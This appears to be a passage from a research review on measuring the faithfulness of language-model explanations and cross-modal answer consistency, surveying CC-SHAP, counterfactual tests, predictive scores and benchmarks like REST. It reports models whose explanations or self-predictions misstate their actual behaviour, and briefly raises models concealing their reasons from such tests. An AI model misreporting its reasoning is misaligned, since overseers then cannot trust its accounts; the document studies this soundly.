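Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. The existing tests disagreed widely. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the share of Llama-2-7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1 percent on the biasing features test to 65 percent on the counterfactual edits test. They take this as support for their view that the tests do not measure faithfulness. The disagreement shows that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, but one of them could still measure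 faithfulness. Some of the spread is also expected, because some tests apply to explanations written before the answer and others to explanations written after it.

CC-SHAP scores varied less between runs. Chat models usually scored higher than their base models, for example 0.13 against −0.11 for Llama-2-7B on the same task, though Falcon did not follow this pattern. Model size made no clear difference. But the highest average score for any model on any task was only 0.35, by GPT-2. On the lobster question, GPT-2's list of empty questions scored 0.43 while Mistral's coherent reasoning scored 0.05, so an explanation can evidently score high without explaining the answer.

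Parcalabescu and Frank had no known cases of faithfulness against which to check CC-SHAP. Zaman and Srivastava later used their altered models to create some. If a model labels "Paris is the capital of France" false because it treats Berlin as the capital, an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful and one that mentions London is not. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP scored the faithful one higher in about 55 percent of the fact-checking cases and did not reliably beat chance on questions that needed several steps. It still did better than the other two measures tested on such explanations.

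### Models that see

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) extended the method to four models that take images and text together. They summed the absolute contributions of text tokens and image patches separately to find each modality's share. The table gives their results for 100 open-ended questions about photographs. The text share is the percentage due to text, and the rest is due to the image.

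| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after answer | Text share, explanation before answer | CC-SHAP, after | CC-SHAP, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The image contributed between 3 and 15 percent to the answers and more than that to every model's explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that barely used the image to decide should use it to explain the decision. The explanation may be made up afterwards, or describing a photograph may simply require more of the image than a one-word answer does. The shares fit both possibilities. The high text share for answers is also weaker evidence that the models neglect the image than it seems, because the text includes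 the question, and hiding the question would spoil the answer even if a model relied heavily on the image. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and have about 7 billion parameters, but Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* that such models still often favour verbal cues over visual evidence.

Most of the edit-based tests did not work on these open-ended questions, with pass rates at or near 0 or 100 percent. One reason is that it's hard to tell when two free-form answers mean the same thing. BakLLaVA first said a horse was "on the sidewalk". After the researchers inserted the words "trial and error", it said the horse was at a "city intersection", which could be the same spot. Comparisons across modalities also have this problem unless their questions have short, fixed answers.

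CC-SHAP can't currently replace that comparison. It compares two outputs that a model produces from one input, but a typed equation and a picture of it are two inputs, one made of tokens and the other of patches. To compare their profiles, a researcher would first have to decide which patches correspond to which tokens, which Parcalabescu and Frank did not attempt.

They acknowledge other limits of the measure. They classify CC-SHAP as a test of self-consistency, like the tests they criticise, and claim only that it comes a step closer to the model's workings. It estimates which parts of the input mattered but does not trace what the model did with them, so the model could use the same words in different computations to produce its answer and its explanation. When an explanation mentions an object in a photograph, they can't say how much that part of the photograph should contribute. They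 also can't show that averaging contributions over the explanation's tokens is the best way to combine them. Balasubramanian and colleagues add that estimates of this kind may misrepresent the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that measuring faithfulness will require research on models' internal mechanisms. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports an early result of this kind. The researchers trained models to make choices according to simple preferences and then asked them to report those preferences. The models that reported accurately represented the preferences in the same place as the mechanism that appeared to produce their reports. The method could distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones as groups, but not yet individually.

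## The case that changed inputs give limited but real evidence

Siegel and colleagues answer Parcalabescu and Frank in an appendix. They accept that a faithful explanation must reflect the process behind an answer, but argue that researchers can learn something about that process from outside the model. If changing part of an input shifts the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers, the model's reasoning depends on that part, at least in that context. Researchers can then check whether the explanation includes this dependence.

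This is a modest inference. If pulling a fuse makes the kitchen go dark, we learn that the kitchen lights depend on that fuse, but not how the wiring runs. Siegel and colleagues add that examining a model's internals has its own risks. One earlier method searched a model's internal activity for signs that the model "knows" an answer is untrue, and later researchers found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues expect that measuring faithfulness robustly may take both changing inputs and examining internals.

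### Measuring how far the answer moves

Siegel and colleagues set out to fix the counterfactual edits test, which inserts a word into the input and fails the model if its answer changes but its explanation omits the word. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The test also measures only whether the top answer changes, so an edit that moves an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent can count as important, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent does not.

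Their replacement measures the size of the shift with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the edit. In one example, Llama 2 70B was given a text saying that four horses were pulling a carriage, and the statement "The horses are scrawny." It gave 75.0 percent to "neutral", 23.6 percent to "contradiction" and 0.1 percent to "entailment". After the word "joyous" was inserted before "horses", the probabilities were 4.9, 94.4 and 0.1 percent. Half the sum of the absolute differences between P(x) and Q(x) is about 0.70, a large shift, and the new explanation mentioned that the horses were joyous.

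The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, measured over many edits. Suppose four inserted words cause shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation is 0.95. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.32, and if they mention only the first and last, it is 0. A model can no longer score well by repeating the whole input, because mentioning every word doesn't show which ones mattered.

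The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them.

| Task | Unfaithful on the older test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Which of two statements defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The new score shows that the older test was misleading about the common-sense questions. Their explanations looked the most faithful on that test because they repeated so much of the question that they usually mentioned the inserted word whether it mattered or not. The largest of the three Llama 2 models had the highest correlation on every task, but even a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation in the shifts unexplained.

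The probabilities matter less than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models and recalculated the score using only whether the top answer changed. This version accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the original score. Researchers can therefore use it when a company does not release its model's probabilities, though on a single question the probabilities can still show a shift that leaves the top answer unchanged.

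One of their examples shows both the value and the limits of such tests. Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and gave a probability of 0.2 percent that the text implied he was outdoors. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the probability rose to 93.8 percent, but the model's explanation cited only the sweeping. The edit revealed that "greyish" mattered, which readers would not have guessed, but it did not show how the word affected the answer. Like "blue" in the earlier test, it may only have drawn the model's attention to another part of the text.

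### From an inserted word to a new modality

A picture of a typed equation is also a changed input, so the same reasoning applies. If the picture preserves the information, and a model reliably answers 5 to the typed version and −9 to the picture, its answer depends on the format and not only on the question's content. This conclusion requires no assumptions about the model's internals.

The word "reliably" matters because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A researcher who wants to attribute a changed answer to the modality should therefore also ask the typed question several times, and with small changes to its spacing and punctuation. If these change the answer as often as the picture does, the researcher has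 no reason to single out the modality.

Switching modality also changes much more of the input than inserting a word does. Siegel and colleagues kept everything else in the prompt fixed, including 20 worked examples, so that only the new word could explain a shift. Turning text into a picture replaces all the vectors that represent the equation and sends the input through an encoder. A changed answer shows that something about the format mattered, but the cause could be the encoder, the layout or the font. It doesn't show that the model switched to a different method of solving equations. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that sensitivity to trivial changes undermines the Prediction Assumption, which links similar decisions to similar reasoning.

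An unchanged answer supports the weaker conclusion that this change of format did not alter the answer to this question. It may still have altered the probabilities. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.95 for the typed equation, with 0.03 for −9 and 0.02 for everything else. For the picture, it gives 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. It will normally answer 5 both times and count as consistent, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.40. A slightly harder picture might change the answer to −9.

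The model may also have made little use of the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models can still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers remove every word that expresses it. Similarly, a model that remembers the answer to a well-known problem could recognise the problem from a few words in any modality and give that answer. So even many matches don't rule out a mismatch on the next question. But many matches on varied questions do give a reason to expect another match, and some researchers think faithfulness should be about this kind of expectation.

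### Faithfulness as help with prediction

Noah Siegel also worked on *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judges a model's explanations by how well they let someone else anticipate its other answers. If a model says that it judged a patient to have heart disease mainly because of his age, an observer should be better able to predict its answer for a younger patient. The test has four steps:

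1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer a related question.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

If A is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and B its accuracy with them, the score is (B − A) / (1 − A), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produce. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, so the score is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35 percent.

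The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a real record in words, such as a patient's or an employee's, and the related question described another record that differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with scores from 11 to 37 percent. Averaged over all models, scores ranged from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes.

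A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and the drop was smaller still for the other four families. The difference is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to the process behind the answer.

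Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Randomness in the models' answers can't explain most of the shortfall. An ideal predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8 percent, while the model's explanations scored 35.6 percent.

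People seem to benefit less than predictor models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but explanations that raise confidence much more than accuracy could leave users worse off.

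### What this means for a consistency score

On the predictive account, a consistency score is useful because it equals the accuracy of an observer who sees a model's answer to a typed question and always predicts the same answer when the question is shown as a picture. GPT-4V scored 72 percent on school-level equations, so this observer would have been right 72 percent of the time and could expect about the same accuracy on new equations of the same kind.

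The observer needs no explanation to do this and learns nothing about why the model answered 5. An explanation would help only by showing which answers will change. If GPT-4V's explanations had raised the observer's accuracy from 72 to 79 percent, that would have been a quarter of the possible improvement. If the model were perfectly consistent, the observer would already be right every time, and a change of modality could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. When a model's consistency score is high, users can therefore rely on getting the same answer in a new format, but they lose one way of testing the model's explanations.

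Asking the model whether the format will matter is not a substitute for measuring it. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model a problem as text or as an image and asked what it would answer if it had both. They then supplied both and compared the answers. In two of the tasks, the text and image carried the same information:

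| Task | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | 0% | 7.4% |
| The maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |

These are medians over the models and the two starting formats. In the most extreme case, 82 percent of a model's answers changed. The models correctly identified that the second version added no information, but mispredicted their own behaviour. Asking for a prediction itself changed some answers, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when the researchers used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison. They generated each answer only once, so they couldn't measure how stable any single answer was.

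When the models saw both versions first, they claimed on 88 percent of the network problems that either version alone would have led to the same answer. This was true of 55 percent. Javadov and colleagues describe their test as behavioural and say it shows what a model does, not how it computes.

### Whether prediction is enough

An observer can predict a model's answers correctly from a false account of its process. The imaginary equation-solver described earlier tries small whole numbers until one fits. If it claims to subtract 4 and halve the result, an observer who believes this will correctly predict every answer that is a small whole number. The predictions will fail only when the solution is a fraction or a large number. Including such equations in the test would expose the false claim, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* accepts that its test's validity depends on which related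 questions are chosen. But no test can include every related question, and someone who doesn't already suspect the solver's method may not think to include equations with fractional solutions.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar argument about science. A model can predict a natural phenomenon perfectly without working the way the phenomenon does, so better predictions alone never justify a claim about mechanism. They are writing about how models relate to the world, but their reasoning also applies to explanations of models. Similarly, Cho and Park found an internal signal that predicted whether a model's answers to audio and images would differ, but altering the signal left the answers almost unchanged.

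Another problem is that predictors can often guess a model's outputs without any explanation of how it works. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of small text classifiers. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the predictors were right more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. The classifiers had got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50 percent. The predictors evidently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers, and explanations added little. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* guards against this by counting only the improvement over predictions made without the explanation. But an explanation can improve predictions without containing anything about how the classifier works. When Poché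 and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the most helpful "explanation" was one that only revealed which name belonged to which label.

The reply is that most users need prediction. Someone deciding whether to type in a table of figures or upload a photograph wants to know whether the answer will be the same, and doesn't need an account of the model's attention heads. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes learning how a model behaves around a given input as the main way users benefit from explanations. Oh and Jin agree that accurate tracking is enough when the purpose is prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want explanations that help people act, but they insist that explanations must be faithful to be useful, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

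The reply is convincing for questions about reliability, as long as new cases resemble the tested ones. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know why a model refused their application. Changing the input can still help that person. If changing only the stated age turns the refusal into an approval, age made a difference, regardless of how the model explained the refusal. Comparing a typed form with a scanned one can show only whether the format made a difference, because the age is the same in both.

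Prediction is also a weak safeguard against a model that hides its reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports an average score and cautions that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The tests used models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the paper leaves open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to conceal its reasons.

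## What a consistency score measures

Using a consistency score as evidence of shared reasoning, and not only to predict the model's next answer, requires ruling out other sources of agreement. A model's two answers may match because the question was easy, there were only four options, or the model gives the same default answer whenever it is stuck. They may differ because the model misread a digit or its answers vary from run to run. How much each of these matters depends partly on how researchers construct the two versions of a question.

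### Matching the questions

The simplest method is to turn typed text into a picture. Van Sprang and colleagues do this in REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), the benchmark that includes the systems of equations described earlier. Both versions contain the same words and symbols, but one may be harder to read. *Reading, Not Thinking* reports that changing the font alone shifted accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and that a handwriting font lowered it most. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that larger or more standard fonts nearly closed the gap between text and images. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), restyling a whole passage had little effect on how models used it, but highlighting the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

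The gap can also reverse. *Reading, Not Thinking* reports that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 51.9 percent of questions about scientific papers from text and 77.3 percent from images of the pages. A score from one style of image may therefore not hold for a scanned page or a photograph.

A second method uses different notations for the same object. *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pairs the plot of a function with its formula, and the drawing of a network with a table of its connections or a story about roads between cities. A model can't solve these pictures by copying out words, so the test involves more than reading text. But two notations with the same information can require different work. GPT-4 Turbo counted the breakpoints in jagged lines correctly 5.9 percent of the time from the plot and 86.7 percent from the formula. Such a formula normally lists each straight segment separately,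 so the segments are easy to count.

Accuracy also varies between notations within text. GPT-4 Turbo correctly determined whether two points in a network were connected 95.1 percent of the time from the story, 80.5 percent from the table and 75.8 percent from the drawing. Most of the 19-point drop from story to drawing already appears between the story and the table, which are both text, so comparing only the story with the drawing would overstate the effect of modality.

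Tang and colleagues face the same difficulty in SEAM, which has 3,200 multiple-choice questions on chess, chemistry, music and networks. Its text and image versions also differ slightly in content. For example, the standard chess string records whether a king may still castle, which a picture of the board can't always show, though they report that this affects very few questions. GPT-5's results add to the evidence that reading errors lower agreement on SEAM. It solved 79.1 percent of the network questions from text and 68.4 percent from drawings, but 99.9 percent when it had both. If faulty reasoning had caused its errors, a second copy of the same information should not have helped so much. However, *Compose and Fuse* (2025) tested other models on IsoBench and found that adding the image to the text helped little or not at all.

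XModBench, by Wang and colleagues, also covers audio, and its pairs match least closely. Each of its 10,220 questions appears in six arrangements of text, image and sound, for a total of 61,320. The same dog may appear as a photograph, a recording of a bark or the words "dog barking". These refer to the same thing but carry different information, since a photograph may not show whether the dog is barking. In the music questions, the genre can appear as an album cover, a clip or its name, and the name gives the answer away. Wang and colleagues also compare accuracy between arrangements instead of checking whether individual answers match. Their test can show that a model is weak at audio, as it did for the models they tried, but it provides little evidence about whether the model reasons the same way in each modality. A spoken reading of a typed question would be a closer match, although speech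 leaves out spelling and layout.

### REST and its 15 models

REST controls content best among these benchmarks. Van Sprang and colleagues released it in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. It combines their own 150 equation puzzles with questions from three existing collections: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (math word problems). As with the puzzles, models answer each question in text, image and mixed forms, and also transcribe it. The researchers left out questions with more than 800 characters or with typesetting code, and each model's main scores cover only the questions whose letters and digits it copied perfectly.

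They report three measures:

- The Render-Equivalence Rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in all three forms. This is the consistency score, extended from two forms to three.
- Max Modal Coverage is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one form.
- The Cross-Modality Failure Rate is the share of those solvable questions that the model fails in at least one form.

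Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions in every form, 15 in only one or two forms, and 5 in none. On two of those five, it gives the same wrong answer in every form. Its consistency score is 82 percent because its answers match on 82 questions. Its coverage, the share of questions it solves in at least one form, is 95 percent. Its failure rate, the share of those 95 questions that it doesn't solve in every form, is 15/95, or about 16 percent. Multiplying coverage by one minus the failure rate gives the 80 percent that it solved in every form, which excludes the two questions with matching wrong answers.

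The table shows averages over the four collections. The last column comes from REST+, a harder version with ten different pictures of each question.

| Model | Perfect transcriptions | Consistency score | Failure rate | Consistency score on REST+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0% | 90.7% | 8.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.2% | 90.3% | 8.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 97.5% | 84.7% | 13.6% | 69.4% |
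| InternVL3-14B | 95.3% | 78.4% | 19.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.5% | 75.8% | 21.3% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-Small | 98.4% | 73.6% | 23.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.8% | 71.3% | 26.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.8% | 64.6% | 31.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite | 98.3% | 54.3% | 40.3% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.5% | 53.9% | 42.3% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 97.9% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 24.5% |
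| InternVL3-2B | 90.7% | 32.9% | 63.7% | 31.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 90.3% | 19.4% | 79.3% | 14.1% |
| Phi-4 | 94.0% | 14.9% | 82.3% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 70.3% | 6.6% | 98.0% | 5.8% |

Misreading explains little of the disagreement on REST. Adding the misread questions back in lowered no model's score by more than 1.6 points. A test in *Reading, Not Thinking* supports this. InternVL3-8B solved 42.5 percent of a set of math word problems given as images, but 87.9 percent when given its own transcriptions as text, so it could evidently read the problems. Across all the models and tasks in that study, the rate of misread words correlated only weakly with accuracy on the transcriptions (0.16), though a single misread minus sign can make an answer wrong while barely changing that rate.

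Model size doesn't explain much of the difference in scores either. On REST, the 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 scored 80.8 percent and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 78.4 percent. The settings may matter more. Van Sprang and colleagues asked every model to work step by step, but they turned off Claude Haiku 4.5's extended thinking and ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, so neither model was tested at its best.

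### Resolution, colour and the number of versions

REST+ shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions in three fonts at three resolutions, plus one version in coloured text. Low resolution seems to have lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency score only by causing the model to misread the text. Its score was 53.6 percent at 50 dots per inch and 76.3 percent at 200. At 50 dots per inch, it transcribed only 57.4 percent of the pictures perfectly, but its score on those it transcribed perfectly was 78.5 percent, slightly higher than its score at 200.

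GPT-5-mini's score, by contrast, rose from 75.1 percent at the lowest resolution to 84.0 at the highest, even on pictures that it transcribed perfectly. Gemma-3-12B's fell from 73.0 to 65.7. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that higher resolution improves consistency even after they control for reading, but the results show this for only some of the models. The control is also imperfect, because the questions that a model can read in a blurry picture may be shorter or easier than the rest.

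The evidence on colour is weaker. Every model was more accurate with at least one of six colours than with black text at the same resolution. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, went from 81.9 percent with black to 86.8 with red. But the researchers gave each question only one colour, so each colour covers a different sixth of the questions, about 180. With so few questions, a five-point difference could easily be chance, especially when the colour compared with black is the best of six. Thirteen of the 15 models did better with red than with black, and ten did worse with blue, as one would expect if the red questions happened to be easier than the blue ones.

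In REST+, most models' accuracy differed by less than two points between fonts. *Reading, Not Thinking* got a conflicting result, which it attributes to its focus on accuracy instead of consistency. But van Sprang and colleagues also measured accuracy by font, so the choice of fonts more likely explains the conflict.

A REST score requires three answers to match, while a REST+ score can require eleven, so lower scores on REST+ don't show that varied pictures make models much less consistent. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer 5 percent of the time, independently for each version, and never gives the same unusual answer twice to a question. All three answers will match on about 86 percent of questions, but all eleven will match on only 57 percent. GPT-5-mini scored 85.8 percent on the MMLU part of REST and 67.6 percent on REST+, a smaller drop than this calculation predicts. Consistency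 scores are comparable only if they require the same number of answers to match.

### What accuracy alone dictates

A difference in a model's accuracy between modalities limits how consistent it can be. Let p be its accuracy on typed questions, q its accuracy on the image versions and C its consistency score. If p is larger than q, the model must get at least a share p − q of the questions right as text and wrong as images, and its two answers to each of those questions differ. So C can't exceed 1 − |p − q|.

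There is also a lower limit. The model gets a share 1 − p wrong as text and 1 − q wrong as images. Even if these never overlap, it gets the remaining p + q − 1 right both times, and if each question has one correct answer, those answers match. Together,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ C ≤ 1 − |p − q|

Zhang and colleagues did not calculate these limits. The table works them out from the accuracies they reported for GPT-4V.

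| Task | Accuracy, text and image | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-level equations | 44%, 24% | 0% | 80% | 72% |
| College-level calculus | 62%, 28% | 0% | 66% | 62% |
| Logic questions | 64%, 44% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
| Reading comprehension | 100%, 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Table sums | 93%, 3% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Math word problems | 40%, 36% | 0% | 96% | 92% |
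| Following arrows | 34%, 28% | 0% | 94% | 67% |

GPT-4V answered every typed reading comprehension question correctly, so its image answers matched its typed answers exactly when they were correct. The consistency score therefore had to equal the image accuracy, 74 percent. For table sums, the reported score of 10 percent is the highest that the two accuracies allow, though it looks like extreme inconsistency. The large drop in accuracy is a real finding, but the consistency score adds almost nothing to it.

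Zhang and colleagues write that consistency "can be high or low regardless of per modality accuracy". This is true for the math word problems, where almost any score was possible, but it becomes less true as models improve. A model that is 95 percent accurate in both modalities is at least 90 percent consistent, however it arrives at its answers.

When questions are harder, nearly equal accuracies are compatible with a wide range of consistency scores. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, GPT-5.2 scored 95.8 percent on grade-school math problems presented as text and 96.5 percent when they were presented as images, so its consistency was between 92.3 and 99.3 percent. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 81.3 percent with text and 80.1 percent with images, so its consistency could have been anywhere from about 61 to 99 percent. For newer models, researchers have often published only accuracies.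 *TokenSwap*, for instance, reports a gap of 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash, the smallest of any model it tested. That gap limits the model's consistency to at most about 96 percent, but the actual figure could be lower.

Readers can also use the limits to find problems in published figures. In an extra test with chess positions, van Sprang and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini answered 96.4 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly from text, 94.0 percent from a diagram and 61.5 percent from a photograph. With those accuracies, all three answers could match on at most 65.1 percent of the questions, but the reported consistency score is 77.5. These figures can't all describe the same set of questions. Perhaps the score covers only positions that the model identified correctly, while the accuracies cover all positions.

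### Agreement from unrelated errors

Within the limits, the score depends on whether the model makes its errors on the same questions in each form. If the errors are unrelated, multiplying its accuracies in the different forms predicts how often it will be right in all of them. The predictions below use the accuracies that van Sprang and colleagues report for the equation puzzles, but do not appear in their paper.

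| Model | Accuracy, text, mixed and image | Predicted success in all three | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.7%, 95.3%, 97.3% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7%, 95.3%, 97.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.2%, 87.9%, 75.2% | 57.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.0%, 72.7%, 76.0% | 46.4% | 63.3% |

In these four rows, all the reported agreement comes from questions that the model solved in every form, so the last two columns are comparable. GPT-5-mini transcribed 149 puzzles perfectly and, across the three forms, gave 13 wrong answers on 12 of them. It solved every puzzle in at least one form. Its score of 91.9 percent is about what unrelated errors would produce. The score is not evidence of a common process, because a model with three separate but equally accurate processes would be expected to score about the same. It also does not rule out a common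 process that makes occasional random errors. With only 13 errors, a weak tendency to fail on the same puzzles could go unnoticed.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a much lower consistency score than GPT-5-mini but more of the overlap that might suggest shared processing. It solved 69.1 percent of the puzzles in all three forms, compared with a predicted 57.6 percent. GPT-5-mini would rank far ahead on consistency, mostly because it is better at solving equations.

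The result for GPT-5-mini is specific to this task. On the GSM-Symbolic word problems, its accuracies in the three forms were 95.1, 93.7 and 94.1 percent. If its errors were independent across forms, it would have answered 83.9 percent of questions correctly in all three. Its coverage and failure rate imply that it did so on about 90.6 percent, so its errors fell on the same questions more often than they would by chance.

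### Correcting for chance, and for difficulty

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, offer a general correction for chance, which they call error consistency. They developed it to find out whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. They first count how often two systems are both right or both wrong, as a share c_obs of all the questions. If the systems have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

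c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency is the observed excess divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that two systems' right and wrong answers overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate systems, as the share of questions on which one would have to copy the other to produce the observed overlap, if it answered the rest independently.

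For GPT-4V's reading comprehension, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.74, so κ is 0 and the raw score of 74 percent is no higher than expected by chance. κ had to be 0 here, because the model made no errors on the text for the image errors to coincide with. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* points out that the range of κ depends on how far the two accuracies differ, and that κ is undefined when both are perfect. κ works best on questions that a model gets right fairly often but not always, and about equally often in each modality.

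SEAM's questions are closer to that condition. They have four options, so two unrelated wrong answers will match a third of the time. Tang and colleagues estimate the agreement expected by chance as p² + (1 − p)²/3 for two modalities of equal accuracy, and conclude that most models' agreement is not far above it. GPT-5-mini, which had the highest agreement, answered 78.7 percent of questions correctly as text and 65.3 percent as images. Using these two accuracies in place of a single p gives an expected agreement of 53.9 percent, compared with 63.0 percent observed. The model's accuracy alone could therefore explain most of the agreement.

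Even agreement above chance doesn't establish a common process, because some questions are harder than others for almost everyone. Suppose two students at different schools each get 95 percent of the easy half of an exam right and 45 percent of the hard half, and their errors within each half are unrelated. Both score 70 percent overall, so c_exp is 0.58. But they are both right or both wrong on 70.5 percent of the questions, which makes κ about 0.30. The agreement above chance comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two halves. GPT-4V's κ was at least 0.30 on the logic questions and 0.31 on calculus, so differences in difficulty could account for values of this size.

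The same explanation could also account for Qwen2.5-VL-32B's results on the equation puzzles, since a third of the puzzles have three unknowns, a third four and a third five. A researcher could calculate the expected agreement separately for each number of unknowns. Doing this by subject on SEAM raises GPT-5-mini's expected agreement only from 53.9 to 54.5 percent, but questions within a subject also vary in difficulty.

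A better control is to compare the model with a different one. If the model's errors on images overlap with its own errors on text no more than with another model's errors on text, the overlap is probably due to the questions. Billa used this logic to compare speech models with systems built on different language models. The control is needed because two different networks can also have a high κ. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of image-recognition networks with different designs overlapped even more than the errors of different people.

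Geirhos and colleagues treat a κ above 0 as a sign that two systems use similar strategies. They describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies, because Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always return the same list by different steps. But similar errors are necessary only if the systems apply their strategies reliably. A student who makes random slips with a sound method will not repeat them on a second attempt, even when using the same method.

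### Matching mistakes

Billa compared mistakes rather than right answers because two right answers barely help tell whether one process or two produced them. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time in each modality. If one process produces both answers and they always match, both will be right 90 percent of the time. If two separate processes make unrelated errors, both will still be right 81 percent of the time.

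Matching wrong answers can be strong evidence of a single process. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a single process produces matching wrong answers 10 percent of the time. Two separate processes are both wrong 1 percent of the time, and on an open-ended question their wrong answers may match in only one of 20 such cases, or 0.05 percent of the time. Matching wrong answers are then 200 times as likely under a single process. With four options to choose from, unrelated mistakes match far more often, and the ratio falls to 30. For the equation 2x + 4 = |−17 + 3|, two answers of −9 would therefore be stronger evidence of a single process than two answers of 5, because they suggest that the model ignored the absolute value bars both times.

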